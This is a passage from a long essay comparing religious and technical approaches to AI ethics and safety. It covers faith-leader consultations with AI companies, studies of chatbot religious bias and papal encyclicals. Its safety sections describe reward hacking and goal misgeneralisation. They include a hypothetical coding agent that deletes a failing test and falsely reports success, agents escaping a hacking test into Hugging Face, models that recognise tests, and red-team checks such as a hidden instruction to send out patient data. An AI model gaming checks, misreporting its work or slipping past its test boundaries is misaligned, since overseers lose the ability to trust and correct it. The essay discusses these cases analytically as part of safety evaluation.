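### The Faith-AI Covenant

Shields is a partner in a newer effort, the Faith-AI Covenant. Al Marzouqi's alliance organised the Covenant's first roundtable, held in New York in late April 2026. The Geneva-based alliance began in 2018 to involve religious leaders in work against extremism, human trafficking and child abuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the roundtable. The religious participants came from more than 15 communities and included the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Baha'i International Community, the Sikh Coalition and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America.

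Despite the name, the participants have yet to agree on a covenant. Shields described the goal as an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by. The organisers planned further roundtables in Beijing, Nairobi, Abu Dhabi and elsewhere. A finished covenant would be as voluntary as the Rome Call unless they add some penalty for breaking it.

Al Marzouqi and Shields also want developers and faith leaders to design ways of detecting exploitation and radicalisation. They support a verified, "consensus-based" body of religious knowledge that would help AI systems avoid false accounts of a faith. Consensus is possible on many facts, such as the month in which Muslims fast, but not on who should have led the Muslims after Muhammad died, which Sunnis and Shias have disputed ever since. A reference work could still describe both positions accurately, provided its editors did not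 try to reconcile them.

They name the United Arab Emirates as their main inspiration and mention that Microsoft ranked the country among the leaders in workplace use of AI. That ranking measures how much people use AI, not how ethically they use it.

### Anthropic's consultations

Anthropic has courted religious leaders more openly than any other AI company. It trains its chatbot, Claude, using a 29,000-word "constitution" that describes the values and behaviour the company wants. The Indian Express reported that religious and ethics leaders helped make this document. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), saying that it sought "feedback and input" from people in different fields and traditions.

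Those exchanges grew into a series of meetings with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic wants to learn how good character forms, and especially how it holds up under pressure. A chatbot that can identify the flaws in a user's business plan may still praise it because the user wants praise, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Religious communities have long tried to teach people to be honest when flattery is easier, and the company hopes their experience will carry over to machines. DeSteno's objection applies more strongly here than it did to Al Marzouqi and Shields, because Anthropic wants help forming character as well as choosing values. A novice in a monastery learns honesty partly by living with people who know when he is lying, and it is unclear what could replace that in training a model.

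Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended one of these meetings early in 2026 with Christians from several denominations. Anthropic's staff explained their models in lay terms, and the visitors then responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should use a chatbot to learn to read, according to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*. Business Report (2026) quoted Sullivan as saying that a year earlier she would not have called Anthropic a company that cared about religious ethics.

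The visitors also discussed what Claude is. In beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, a participant recalled that some staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature they owed a moral duty to, while others found that idea unhelpful. Several senior employees became visibly emotional. The Cosmos Institute reports that Anthropic has held more than a dozen such gatherings, and that some guests received bound copies of the constitution. Several of those guests thought the company had designed the book to look like scripture.

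These meetings are consultations in which Anthropic chooses the guests and the questions and can ignore what it hears. The company does not list the traditions it has consulted.

### Olah at the Vatican

Anthropic's most prominent religious engagement was Chris Olah's speech at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on 25 May 2026. Olah told the pope and cardinals that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial survival, the need to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said these pressures will always influence the people in a laboratory, however sincere they are. Anthropic published the whole speech (Olah 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*).

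Anthropic is under heavy commercial pressure. In 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and took the first formal step towards going public. Investors who pay that price expect growth, and a safety team that wants to delay a profitable model has to argue against that expectation.

Olah concluded that AI needs critics outside these incentives, who will tell the laboratories when they are failing. He asked the Church for help with three questions in particular. The first was how to share AI's gains with poor countries if it displaces human labour on a large scale. He said no mechanism exists for sharing them. The second was what a good life for people and families would look like once AI models are everywhere. The third was what the models are. His team keeps finding internal states in them that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and he does not know what that means.

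His admission is useful because he had a financial reason not to make it. But it supports a stronger conclusion than his. If good intentions cannot overcome the incentives, criticism that relies only on those intentions will often fail too. In an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, Shlomit Wagman (2026) took the speech as a reason for governments to act. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future. Unlike a bishop who criticizes Anthropic, a regulator can stop it from releasing a model.

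### The Athens summit and its researchers

The day after Olah spoke, Christian and Jewish leaders met in Athens for a summit on AI ethics, where the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong gave the main speech. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, the participants reaffirmed the joint statement from Rome and its five principles, which include accuracy and the common good. The statement, like the other agreements, is not binding on companies. The participants promised to put the principles into practice, and the summit's leaders are preparing AI training for clergy.

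The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), which Gong had announced in Rome in October 2025, released its first three studies at the summit in Athens. Its members come from Brigham Young University (BYU, Latter-day Saint), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic), Baylor University (Baptist) and Yeshiva University (Jewish). They want to give companies measurements because complaints that chatbots neglect religion are easy to dismiss without data. Josh Coates, one of the researchers, suggested telling the companies, "We're not hysterical, we're not fanatics" (Deseret News, 2026).

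#### How often chatbots mention religion

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tested whether chatbots bring up religion when people ask for advice about ordinary life. They began with 343 questions, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" None of the questions was meant to be explicitly about religion. A survey of 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten questions, then measured whether people would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

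The researchers kept 150 questions and put each of them once to 27 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was itself one of the 27, judged the answers. A single mention of prayer, a rabbi or even meditation earned full marks. On average, only about 8% of the answers passed. Deseret News and Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) published results by subject:

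| Subject of the question | How often people considered religion relevant | How often the models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Personal ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The gap is probably much smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch between people and models. They had also used software to select questions for which religion seemed important to a good answer.

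The survey wording is another problem, because the researchers asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people" rather than an answer from a chatbot. Someone may expect a friend to mention prayer after a funeral and still not want it from a machine that knows nothing about her beliefs. One of the 150 questions was "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years, and the researchers counted the lack of religion as an omission, though many believers would consider that answer complete.

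The scoring was not always reliable either. When a user asked what to do after making many mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested a therapist, a counsellor or a "spiritual advisor", but the judge recorded no religious content. Wingate and colleagues also claim that models mention religion more readily in abstract questions about death and meaning than in practical troubles such as grief. Their results for the 150 questions show the opposite, as does the table. Perhaps the claim describes the original 343 questions.

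Even so, the study provides fair evidence that chatbots often send people to therapists and friends without mentioning clergy. A widower who has stopped going to his synagogue might be glad if a chatbot suggested calling his rabbi. The researchers do not want religion in every answer but suggest that a chatbot could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective.

#### Advice about changing religion

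*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI models respond to people considering religious conversion. Each model was told that a user had belonged to one religion all his life and felt drawn to another, and was asked for its thoughts. The prompts covered all 182 possible moves between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics. Twenty models gave 3,640 answers, which GPT-5.4 scored from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement).

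For each religion *r*, the researchers calculated the average score *J* when users wanted to join and the average score *L* when they wanted to leave. If a model averages 5 for people who want to become Sikhs and 4 for Sikhs who want to leave, the difference is +1, and the model favours Sikhism. A model's overall asymmetry is the average size of these differences across all *R* = 14 groups, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

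Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J*ᵣ − *L*ᵣ|

A model could score zero by treating all converts alike, whether it urged caution or congratulated them, but none of the twenty models did. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage a Jehovah's Witness to leave their faith were 58% higher than for a Catholic. Grok 4.20 was the least even-handed. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the others tended to encourage it.

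The averages don't show how sharply the models disagreed. Buddhism looks neutral overall because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while several others strongly disfavoured it. Someone thinking of becoming a Buddhist could therefore get quite different advice depending on which app they use.

Six people checked 28 of the answers and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4's scores. The main limits are that the test used a single short message with no earlier conversation, and that the judge was told to look for bias, which may have made it find more. Nobody has measured whether such answers change what people do.

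Israelsen and colleagues do not claim that the differences are bias, and they are right to be careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report "high psychological costs of leaving". If that is true, a friend would mention it, but a model that treated every religion identically would have to leave it out. BYU's press release was less careful, saying that the models had "clear and consistent biases" and putting the number of models at 14, when the papers report 27 and 20.

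#### How much other researchers have done

The third study looked at how rarely researchers examine religious bias. BYU reported that only 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on bias in AI address it, while Deseret News put the figure at under 0.02%. The higher figure is more likely, because the lower one would mean only two or three papers, and Wingate and colleagues cite more than that.

The consortium has also found that newer versions of some models do worse than older ones on 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, though it had not published this result when it presented the others. If the result holds up, companies cannot assume that a generally better model will describe a small religion more accurately.

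### Who pays

The American Security Foundation sponsored the summits in Rome and Athens. Deseret News (2025) reported that a participant in Rome said atheists help fund the foundation because they too want models that are neutral about faith, but he did not name any donors. Without names, an outsider cannot tell whether anyone with a stake in an AI company has paid for a meeting about how such companies should behave.

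The consortium is more open about its money. Wingate and colleagues thank the Simmons Research Endowment and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, named after a Latter-day Saint leader and historian. Coates directs that foundation and co-wrote the papers on omission and conversion. Ten of the omission paper's sixteen authors work at BYU, as do all of Coates's co-authors on the conversion paper. This gives one church a large role in a project that is supposed to represent all faiths. That role does not appear to have biased the conversion results, in which Latter-day Saints were neither among the three most favoured groups nor among the three least favoured. It may matter more in the choice of what to study. In its slides for a June 2026 interfaith forum, CEFE-AI (2026) asked other traditions to contribute their own questions.

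The Future of Life Institute, the AI safety campaign group that organised the statement against superintelligence, funds a project by the Institute for Security and Technology and the network AI and Faith. The project prepares material about AI for clergy to use with their congregations. Unlike the summits, which are aimed at the companies, it is meant to reach the public.

### A cheap reputation

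Companies can gain a lot from these meetings with very little effort. A roundtable takes a few days of an executive's time, and a photograph with a cardinal may reassure customers and legislators who would not read a safety report. Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told the Associated Press that the meetings were "at best" a distraction and at worst drew attention away from things that matter. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with religious groups at the Future of Life Institute, saw "some aspect of PR" in them but also some earnest questioning within the companies.

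Sullivan considers the conversations serious. She compared Anthropic's culture to that of a good college campus and said that other technology companies had engaged with religion less rigorously. Her testimony is useful because she arrived with doubts, but it concerns the quality of the discussion. Employees can be fascinated by a theologian and still release a product as planned. Anthropic did refuse the Pentagon's terms even though doing so hurt the company, which suggests that its ethical talk is at least partly sincere, but Amodei based that refusal largely on the models' unreliability.

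Critics can also use a company's reputation to put pressure on it. Once a company has publicly praised an encyclical in which the pope asks for independent oversight, a journalist can ask why it is lobbying against an oversight bill. This pressure works only if the company's religious partners are willing to embarrass it, and those who value their access may hesitate.

### Whether to build it at all

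Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that discussions of moral AI take for granted that it will be built. When a priest advises a company on how its chatbot should discuss grief, for example, the company has already decided to make the chatbot. Olah illustrated the problem in his speech when he said that leaders of many faiths share the conviction that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", whereas Baker would first ask whether it has to be built.

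Faith leaders can advise on how to make today's chatbots and still oppose making something far more powerful. Paolo Benanti helped write the Rome Call, and Johnnie Moore told the Athens summit that he urges AI companies to treat religion as "wisdom compounding through the centuries". Both also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

The danger is greater for institutions than for individuals. The joint statement from Rome included a red line at superintelligence, but the five principles the Athens participants reaffirmed do not. All five concern how a system should behave once it exists, so a company could satisfy them all and keep building more powerful models as fast as it liked.

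### An average of religions

Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Religious teachings are hard to average. The Catholic Church teaches that a valid, consummated marriage between baptised people lasts until one of them dies, while Judaism and Islam both allow divorce. An average might be that divorce is permissible but regrettable, which is not Catholic teaching and would not help a Catholic who wants to know whether she can remarry in church. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part in the Covenant roundtable, said, more mildly, that religious communities "see priorities differently".

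The anthropologist Webb Keane thinks the problem is more basic than conflicting rules. He told the Associated Press that people conventionally think of religion as a rule book, an idea that suits Judaism, Christianity and Islam, with their scriptures, much better than it suits faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. A developer who asks each religion for its moral principles may get a misleading answer from someone whose religion consists largely of festivals, offerings and duties to ancestors. Tomoko Masuzawa, who studies the history of the idea of world religions, adds that Hindus and Buddhists did not think of their traditions as clearly bounded systems before European scholars arrived.

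Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, fears that an AI model will mix religious traditions until it makes sense of none of them. He says that living religions do learn from one another, but gradually and while keeping their own character.

Anthropic replies that it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview, and wants the model to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". This is a better aim than averaging the traditions when someone asks what Hindus or Catholics believe, because the model can answer for each separately. It gives less guidance when the model has to act. If a user asks for help hiding an affair, the model cannot both help and refuse in order to be fair.

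### Whether the talks have changed a product

The Indian Express reported that it was unclear how far AI companies act on what they hear from religious leaders. The closest to a documented effect is an experiment at Anthropic. In a meeting with scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character, the discussion kept returning to mentors, whom people can consult when someone pushes them to act against their values. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

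Claude often called the tool just before a consequential action. When the researchers built the tool into the model's decision process, they recorded "markedly lower" rates of misbehaviour on several internal tests. They gave no figures, and they do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than the pause. Testing a version that returns an irrelevant message would help separate the two effects.

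This idea from outside Anthropic affected its research, and it bears on safety more directly than most of what the religious leaders asked for. But it came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, and Anthropic describes it as an experiment, not a change to the Claude that customers use. Neither Anthropic, in its account of the talks, nor Olah, in his speech, names a product or policy that the company changed because of religious advice. Anthropic says only that it hopes the conversations might inform the constitution, the training and the choice of tests.

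The consortium could provide better evidence by asking each new generation of models the same questions. If a company's scores rose after meetings with the consortium, that would suggest the company had listened, especially if the scores of companies it had not met stayed the same. But the present scoring would be easy to exploit. A company could pass the test on religious omission by adding "or speak to a member of the clergy" to every answer about personal trouble, without giving wiser advice.

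## How religious and technical accounts of AI risk differ

A chatbot could learn to recommend clergy without anyone at the company planning it. If developers used the consortium's omission test during training, answers that mentioned religion would become more common, whether or not they helped the person asking. Safety researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. Popes have written far more about what designers want than about this kind of failure.

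### Where the danger lies

In section 4 of his 2024 peace message, Francis wrote that machines may work ever more efficiently, but the purpose and meaning of what they do "will continue to be determined or enabled by human beings". He worried that the criteria behind decisions would become less clear, and that producers could then escape their duty to the community. On this account, the harm a machine does can be traced to a person, who should have to answer for it.

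Safety researchers agree that people choose the task. But a developer has to turn that intention into something a computer can score, then train a system that actually pursues it, and either step can fail.

In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, yet the program scored about 20% higher than human players.

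A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is specified correctly. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a game, where the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which nobody could have distinguished from learning to reach the coin until the coin was moved.

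Francis's wording just about covers both cases, because people "enabled" what the programs did. The wording helps people decide afterwards who is responsible, but it would not have helped anyone predict that the boat would go in circles.

Several more things must happen to get from the boat example to a catastrophe. The system must be able to plan and act in the real world, and its aim must differ from its makers' in a way that matters. It must also resist correction, which researchers expect because a system can't achieve any aim once it is switched off. Finally, people must fail to notice or stop it in time. Researchers dispute all of this, especially the last step. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay deliberately written without the usual caveats, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Someone can therefore take the technical account seriously without expecting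 extinction.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. METR, a research group that investigated, judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. The incident shows that capable systems can cause real harm while pursuing something their makers never wanted, so it is too simple to say that people set a machine's purposes. It does not show that the agents were seeking power or that nobody could stop them. Because OpenAI had told them to hack and was testing that skill, the incident also provides little evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary office work.

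The incident also gives Francis some support. People designed the test, gave the agents their tools and built the barriers that failed. A technical investigation can explain why the agents left the test, but someone also has to ask why the company ran the test with those barriers and whether competition had made the company hurry.

### Whose values count

Companies usually align a chatbot in two ways. They pay people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. They also write principles and use a model to evaluate answers against them. In both cases, a fairly small number of employees decide what counts as a good answer, through the raters' instructions or the principles.

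In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo objects to calling only for "the moralization of machines", which he identifies with alignment. A more moral AI, he writes, "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few", because those few would impose their vision on everyone else. The objection has some force even if the few are wise, because a popular chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people. A teacher with eccentric views about marriage reaches thirty pupils, whose other teachers disagree with her.

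Some people in the industry accept much of this. Wagman quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". But alignment researchers have offered several replies.

One objection to Pope Leo's account is that it misunderstands what alignment is for. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* says alignment is "not about loving humanity" but about "robust reasonable compliance". A compliant system follows instructions sensibly, even in unusual situations or under pressure, and does not act on its own theory of the good. This leaves its developers with fewer moral questions to settle, but they still have to decide whose instructions it follows and what is reasonable. For example, they have to decide in advance whether it should write a landlord a letter that will frighten tenants into leaving.

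In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its broader ethical judgement, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Leo should welcome the aim of keeping people in charge. But Anthropic's own official processes have the final say in conflicts over this oversight, which is close to what he means by "a few".

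Another reply is that the technical problem comes first. If nobody can reliably give a model particular values, it hardly matters whether a bishop, a parliament or an engineer chose them. This is true, but Leo's question becomes more urgent as researchers make progress. A company that could make a very capable system do exactly what the company wanted would have solved alignment in the narrow sense, and would also have gained more power over other people.

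In 2023, researchers also asked 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, how a chatbot should handle divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The participants described what they thought the chatbot should pay attention to, then judged which of two considerations would be wiser in a particular situation. The researchers linked these judgements into a "moral graph" showing which considerations many people regard as wiser than others.

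Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values the chatbot should use, although they still disagreed about abortion. The process clarified their thinking, according to 71% of participants, and 75% gained substantial respect for people on the other political side. The people who designed the process reported these results, which do not show that a model trained on the graph would behave well. Agreeing that a chatbot should be kind to a frightened teenager is also easier than agreeing on whether it should help her find a clinic.

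In 2025, OpenAI tried something larger, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts. It then compared their rankings with its own rules for model behavior. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and rejected or postponed other changes. This was better than not asking, but OpenAI chose the questions and could discard any result it disliked. Anthropic keeps the same freedom in its 2026 talks with religious groups. Companies can learn what other people think through surveys and consultations, but Leo's complaint is about who makes the decisions.

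In 2025 some alignment researchers proposed "full-stack alignment". They argued that even a model that does what its operator wants can do harm if the company or market around it rewards the wrong things, so institutions need to be aligned too. This is probably the closest technical researchers have come to Leo's position.

Public input creates a difficulty for Leo too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, summarises the encyclical in his review *RTMH* (2026) as holding that human rights are inviolable and that abortion and euthanasia are gravely wrong. Leo doesn't want a few people to decide what is moral, but he doesn't think a majority can decide it either, even in a vote by a fair sample of humanity. A model that represents everyone's values will sometimes give advice the Church considers wicked, and Leo does not say in paragraph 107 how developers should deal with that.

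### What a machine is

The two accounts come closest in paragraph 98. Leo writes that today's AI systems are "cultivated" more than "built", since developers do not design every detail but "create a framework within which the intelligence 'grows'". He adds that their inner workings remain largely unknown. An engineer can inspect every number inside a language model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular wrong answer.

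Leo's image of AI systems as grown more than built is common among AI researchers. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Chris Olah, who later spoke at the encyclical's launch, was fond of using it. One reader, commenting on a copy of *RTMH* on LessWrong, was surprised to find the image in an encyclical and thought Leo had taken it from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about extinction from AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The reader regretted that nothing else in the book had influenced Leo. However, Leo could have heard the image from many people who do not share the book's conclusion.

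Researchers also disagree about how much it matters that the inner workings of AI models are poorly understood. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* calls interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model do, neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. The history of aspirin gives this view some support. Doctors prescribed it safely for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. Unlike aspirin, however, some AI models can tell when they are being tested, so good results may not predict what they will do afterwards. Interpretability would be useful for that reason.

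In paragraph 99 Leo writes that AI has no body and no experience of work, love or responsibility. He says it also has no conscience, because it makes no moral judgements, does not understand what a situation ultimately means and cannot answer for what it does. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) praises him for denying that AI has intelligence in the human sense and, despite its headline, calls the encyclical "timely, bold and extremely sensible".

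Leo may be right about all of this, but it has very little to do with how dangerous an AI system is, which depends on what the system can do, what it tends to do and what people have connected it to. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without understanding anything, and a chess program can beat its opponent without knowing what losing is like. An AI system without consciousness could still find a flaw in a power company's software and exploit it.

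A machine's lack of a conscience should, if anything, make people more worried. Governments and companies have often failed to do terrible things because a clerk refused, a guard lost his nerve, or someone told a newspaper. A machine that carries out orders without judging good and evil removes those people from the process. Leo makes a version of this point about weapons, but it applies just as well to civilian work such as tax collection.

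Understanding matters to safety in practice, because an agent that cannot tell a practice server from a live one may delete a company's real records by mistake. Better understanding prevents that accident but also makes an agent with a harmful goal more effective. Consciousness could matter indirectly, because people who believe, rightly or not, that their chatbot suffers may refuse to let anyone switch it off.

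Leo returns to the idea of instilling values in AI at the end of paragraph 198, in his discussion of war. He would not accept an autonomous weapon even if it had good values, because he holds that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to AI. An alignment researcher might instead ask how reliably the weapon follows the law of war, and could accept it if it were reliable enough.

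### Superintelligence and extinction in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" do not appear in the encyclical's 82 pages. Leo mentions nuclear war but not biological weapons, and he does not discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. He uses the word "control" mainly when he calls for people to control lethal force and when he criticises a culture that equates a full life with "exerting total control". He hardly considers the possibility that AI might act against its makers, although his description of systems that grow and that nobody fully understands leads naturally to it.

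AI safety writers noticed at once that Pope Leo's document does not discuss misaligned superintelligence. Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, called the omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging text, though he granted that much writing on AI ethics has the same gap. He also found some of Leo's reasoning superficial, but would readily have forgiven that for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies and people who want reckless acceleration. Mowshowitz criticised the same omission but said he was very happy that the pope took the subject seriously.

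Transformer made the complaint more political, asking which encyclical the head of an AI laboratory would rather receive and suggesting that lectures about data sovereignty and water consumption would not trouble such a person much. UnHerd argued almost the opposite, using the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for dire warnings that serve as publicity. It argued that executives who say their product might take over the world are also saying how powerful it is, so a pope who repeated the warning would be advertising for them.

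Both could be right, depending on what comes with the warning. A general fear of superintelligence may impress investors, but a company gains nothing from a pope who says inspectors should be able to stop its next training run because superintelligence is dangerous. Leo could have written the second kind of warning, since he already asks in paragraph 107 for politics capable of slowing things down.

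Other readers were less troubled by the gap. In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, Levin welcomed the text as "a powerful invitation to worldwide engagement" on questions he believes will decide humanity's future. The encyclical can serve as an invitation without listing every danger, and readers who accept it may well go on to read about superintelligence.

Leo may have left the subject out because he expects people to read the encyclical for a very long time. He writes that "any statement regarding AI risks becoming quickly outdated", and a forecast about superintelligence could embarrass the Church within a decade. This is a reasonable reason for not predicting dates, but a weaker reason for omitting biological weapons, which already exist, or companies' stated plans to build superintelligence. Leo could have reported those plans without endorsing them, as the Vatican had reported researchers'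 fear of existential risk in *Antiqua et Nova*.

A LessWrong reader offered the theological explanation that Catholics cannot easily reconcile human extinction caused by AI with their belief in Christ's return. This seems unlikely, because if the belief ruled out extinction by AI, it should also rule out extinction by nuclear war. Leo also told reporters four months later that people must make sure AI could never destroy humanity, apparently without seeing any conflict with his faith.

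The omission weakens some of his other advice. Leo acknowledges that AI could cause mass unemployment, and asks for retraining and help for people who change careers. A translator can retrain as a teacher if schools still need teachers, but not if AI does nearly every job better and more cheaply. But his demands for independent oversight and the ability to slow development would still be useful against a superintelligence, whether or not he had one in mind.

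### Checking a coding agent before release

Suppose a company has built an agent that takes a request in plain English, edits a customer's software, tests the result and puts it online without a programmer. A hospital wants to use it on the system that books appointments.

A technical safety team would probably check these things before release:

- **Cheating:** they give the agent tasks that no honest solution can pass, and count how often it changes the tests or writes code that recognises them.
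- **Limits:** they leave a working password in a file the agent does not need, and see whether it uses the password.
- **Outside instructions:** they hide an order to send out the patient list in a web page the agent will read, and see whether it obeys.
- **Stopping:** they tell it to stop halfway through a task.
- **Misuse:** they ask it to write software that would lock a hospital's records for ransom.

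Someone who worked from the statements of Francis and Leo would have a different list:

- **Responsibility:** a named person at the company and another at the hospital must answer for what the agent does, and have time to review its changes.
- **Patients:** the booking system must serve people who are poor, old or without a smartphone. Francis wrote that human dignity and fraternity must be "indisputable criteria for evaluating" new technologies before anyone uses them.
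- **Workers:** the company should say how it treated the people who labelled its training data, a group Leo discusses in the encyclical, and what will happen to the hospital's programmers.
- **Dependence:** the hospital must be able to manage if the supplier doubles its price.
- **Values:** people outside the company should have a say in what the agent refuses to do.

The technical team could miss harm done by an obedient agent. If the hospital asks it to reduce the number of empty slots, the agent may find that patients from poor districts miss more appointments and write code that double-books their slots. Those patients then wait longer when everyone turns up. The team could miss this because the hospital's figures improve and the agent has not cheated, used a stolen password or ignored an instruction. Someone using the second list would also ask which patients were waiting.

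But that person could miss an agent that cheats. Suppose one of the hospital's tests checks that two patients cannot book the same scanner for the same time. The agent's new code fails the test, so the agent deletes the test and reports that everything passed. The responsible people have signed their forms and had time to read the report, but the report is false. Leo does ask for "rigorous evaluation" of AI, which could include planting passwords and impossible tasks, but he does not say what an evaluation should contain. Those checks would be hard to think of without the idea that a system might pursue something nobody asked for.

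Even a good trial can miss a rare failure. If the agent deletes a test in one task out of 10,000, and each task is independent, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing no deletions. The team would need roughly 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a week, it would delete tests about 100 times a week. A larger trial would not help if the agent behaved better whenever it recognised a trial.

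This is a reason to agree with *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention. The company could log every change, have a second model look for suspicious ones, and make sure the hospital can restore yesterday's version. Someone still has to act on any alarm, so even at three in the morning the hospital needs a person on duty with the authority to switch the agent off, and programmers who can run the booking system without it.

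## What popes ask of governments and what governments have done

A hospital that buys an AI agent can insist that someone with the authority to switch it off is on duty at night, but only a government can require this of every hospital. Between them, Francis and Leo have asked governments for a binding treaty, independent oversight, clear liability, limits on private control of data, and the ability to slow development down. As of late 2026, European law partly addresses oversight and liability, but almost no law anywhere addresses the pace of development.

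### A treaty with one ratification

A binding international treaty on AI already exists, though it is not in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the treaty's principles include respect for human dignity. The parties report on what they have done and meet to discuss it, but the treaty has no court or fines.

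The Holy See, an observer at the Council of Europe since 1970, was one of eleven non-member states that negotiated the text, according to Eunews. It has not signed. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including five of those eleven states and the small states of San Marino and Andorra. The Holy See may see little point in signing because almost nobody develops AI on its territory. Nobody makes nuclear weapons there either, yet it ratified the treaty banning them on the first day it could, in September 2017. Signing would demand little of the Vatican and would make its appeals to other governments more convincing.

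Only the EU has ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), the day Leo signed his encyclical. The convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member. Once enough signatories have ratified, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

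The convention would also do less than Francis wanted. Governments must apply its rules to their own use of AI, but they can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies directly, the EU relies on its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts, who assess the evidence on AI without recommending policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can order a government or a company to do anything. The Holy See has supported this work. One of its diplomats asked for a "rigorous assessment" of AI shortly before the panel was due to present its findings (Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat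 calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*). At the Dialogue on 7 July 2026, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero said that a person must oversee "every critical choice made by an automated system" (Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI*).

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a treaty, have only agreed to talk. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel is still useful because officials could use it to prevent retaliation for an attack nobody ordered, such as an AI agent from one country breaking into a power company in the other.

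### Who can inspect a company

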